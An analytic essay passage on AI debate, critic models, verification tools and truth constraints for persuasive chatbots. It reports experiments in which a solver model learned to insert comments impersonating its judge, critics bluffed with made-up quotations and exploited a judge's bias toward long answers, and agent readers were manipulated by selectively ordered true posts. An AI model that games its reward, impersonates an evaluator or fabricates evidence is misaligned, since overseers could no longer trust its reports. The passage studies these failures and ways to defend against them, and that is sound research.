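The obvious remedy is to reward a model only when it convinces someone of something true. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using maths problems with known answers. One copy of a model wrote solutions, and another, the critic, earned a reward when a weaker judge model judged them correctly.

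The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model did well at telling good solutions from bad ones when the researchers trained it to give the verdict itself. They suspect that the judge was too hard to convince or too erratic for the critic to learn from. A human judge might be easier to convince but would cost far more.

### Debate between models

Debate does not require known answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a human or a weaker model, with each rewarded only for winning. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, each model would do best by arguing for the truth whenever it could.

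An early experiment supported this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about stories that the judges couldn't read, using quotations that software checked against the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after questioning a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer, and 88% after a debate.

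Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one that seemed most convincing. In debates, this helped the side with the right answer more, and model judges became more accurate. With a single adviser, which is also the situation of someone talking privately to a chatbot, it helped the wrong answer more, and the judges became less accurate.

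The judges in that experiment had a strong protection because they knew the verified quotations were real. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without that protection in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their participants read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on obscure scientific and technical topics, and about half began with a false belief. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after.

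That result is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply that only about 92 people read a debate and about 80 had an adviser, so the 9-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started with a lower score, so it had more wrong answers to correct.

Model judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate afterwards, a copy that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. With seven judges drawn from different models, a judge alone in having the wrong answer was more likely to change it than one alone in having the right answer.

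*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why results vary so much. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. The share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones it rejected stayed about the same. Developers would want this result, since s_F fell with little change in s_T. In the other two pairings, the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic.

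One round of criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. A chatbot company could therefore get much of the value of a debate by showing users one good objection to each answer, at least in subjects where users can check the objection.

Debate can also be part of training. In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a solver model for convincing a judge that its maths solutions were right. They trained it with and without a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solutions were wrong. Without the critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

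Without a length limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. With a weaker judge, the critic often bluffed and made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers take steps to prevent it.

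There is also some evidence that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025), although in direct comparisons, arguments against a model's beliefs were rated higher for quality. Two copies of the same model in a debate would share any mistaken belief, so this bias could help the wrong side.

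### Helping the listener check

Developers can also leave the model as it is and give users a way to check what it says. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. In it, 477 people each asked one question of what they thought was a new AI health assistant. The chatbot gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot's style was more conversational.

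Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to verify it before going on, some could choose to click, and some had no such option. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and nearly half of those who could choose to click did so.

People who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the compulsory button is the fairer test. But everything the assistant told people was false, so a tool that made users distrust true answers just as much would have produced the same result. To show that verification creates a truth advantage, researchers would need to give some participants true information and see whether checking it preserved or increased their trust.

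Within seconds, a verification button can provide the kind of feedback that protected people in the puzzle experiments, but only for claims that a source can confirm or refute.

Checking claims one at a time also misses paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, showed that it can mislead models that read social media and report on the news. They used GPT-4.1-mini to select and order true reports about six real events so that the reports suggested a particular rumour without stating it. One set of posts mentioned that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was present when the attack on *Charlie Hebdo* began, and later that he had died. A model that read them concluded that he was the first victim, which none of the posts established.

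Across 1,090 rumours, twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted the suggested rumour more than 65% of the time. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance was 77% with the full procedure, in which separate models drafted, ordered and revised the posts, but 27% when a single model did everything from one prompt. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five readers took a majority vote or another model reviewed their reports, because the readers tended to fill the same gap in the same way.

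Hu and colleagues then built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the rumour, and warns the reader if none does. This made four models' decisions 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate. The rule suits simple claims, such as how many hostages there were. It would suit history or medicine less well, because sound conclusions there often rest on many pieces of evidence, none of which is enough alone. People may not be misled by these arrangements as often as the models were, but Study 3 suggests that true claims can mislead people too.

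### Who decides what is true, and who controls the model

A truth constraint can only make a model argue for claims it classifies as true. Suppose that 95% of the physics claims and 60% of the supplement claims a model classifies as true are in fact true, and that it argues equally well for all of them. People it convinces will then be right 95% of the time about physics and 60% of the time about supplements, and may not notice any difference between the conversations. GPT-4o could follow the constraint in Study 3 because it had a lot of information about well-known conspiracy theories.

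Making a model persuasive only for true claims requires someone to decide what counts as true, which is hard on contested questions. An AI fact-checker can reasonably judge the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but not the disputed claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A model that refused to argue for a laboratory origin, or argued only for it, would leave out a serious possibility. On a question such as whether eating meat is wrong, the constraint can cover the factual claims on each side but not the conclusion. Kenton and colleagues similarly expect the judge of a debate to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible rhetoric in subjects that, unlike maths, have no objective answer to check against.

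Even a perfect referee wouldn't help if the people in charge of a model chose not to use it. The models in Studies 2 and 3 differed only by a few sentences in the system prompt, which the company that writes the prompt can delete. GPT-5.2's resistance was stronger, since it persisted under a prompt that allowed it to lie, but further training might remove it, as fine-tuning removed GPT-4o's safeguards.

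A developer could also undo a truth constraint accidentally. In one version of their debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm any correct solution. But they still rewarded it for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, and by the end of training it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to attack. A company that told its chatbot to be truthful, then trained it to win over as many customers as possible, might get a similar result.
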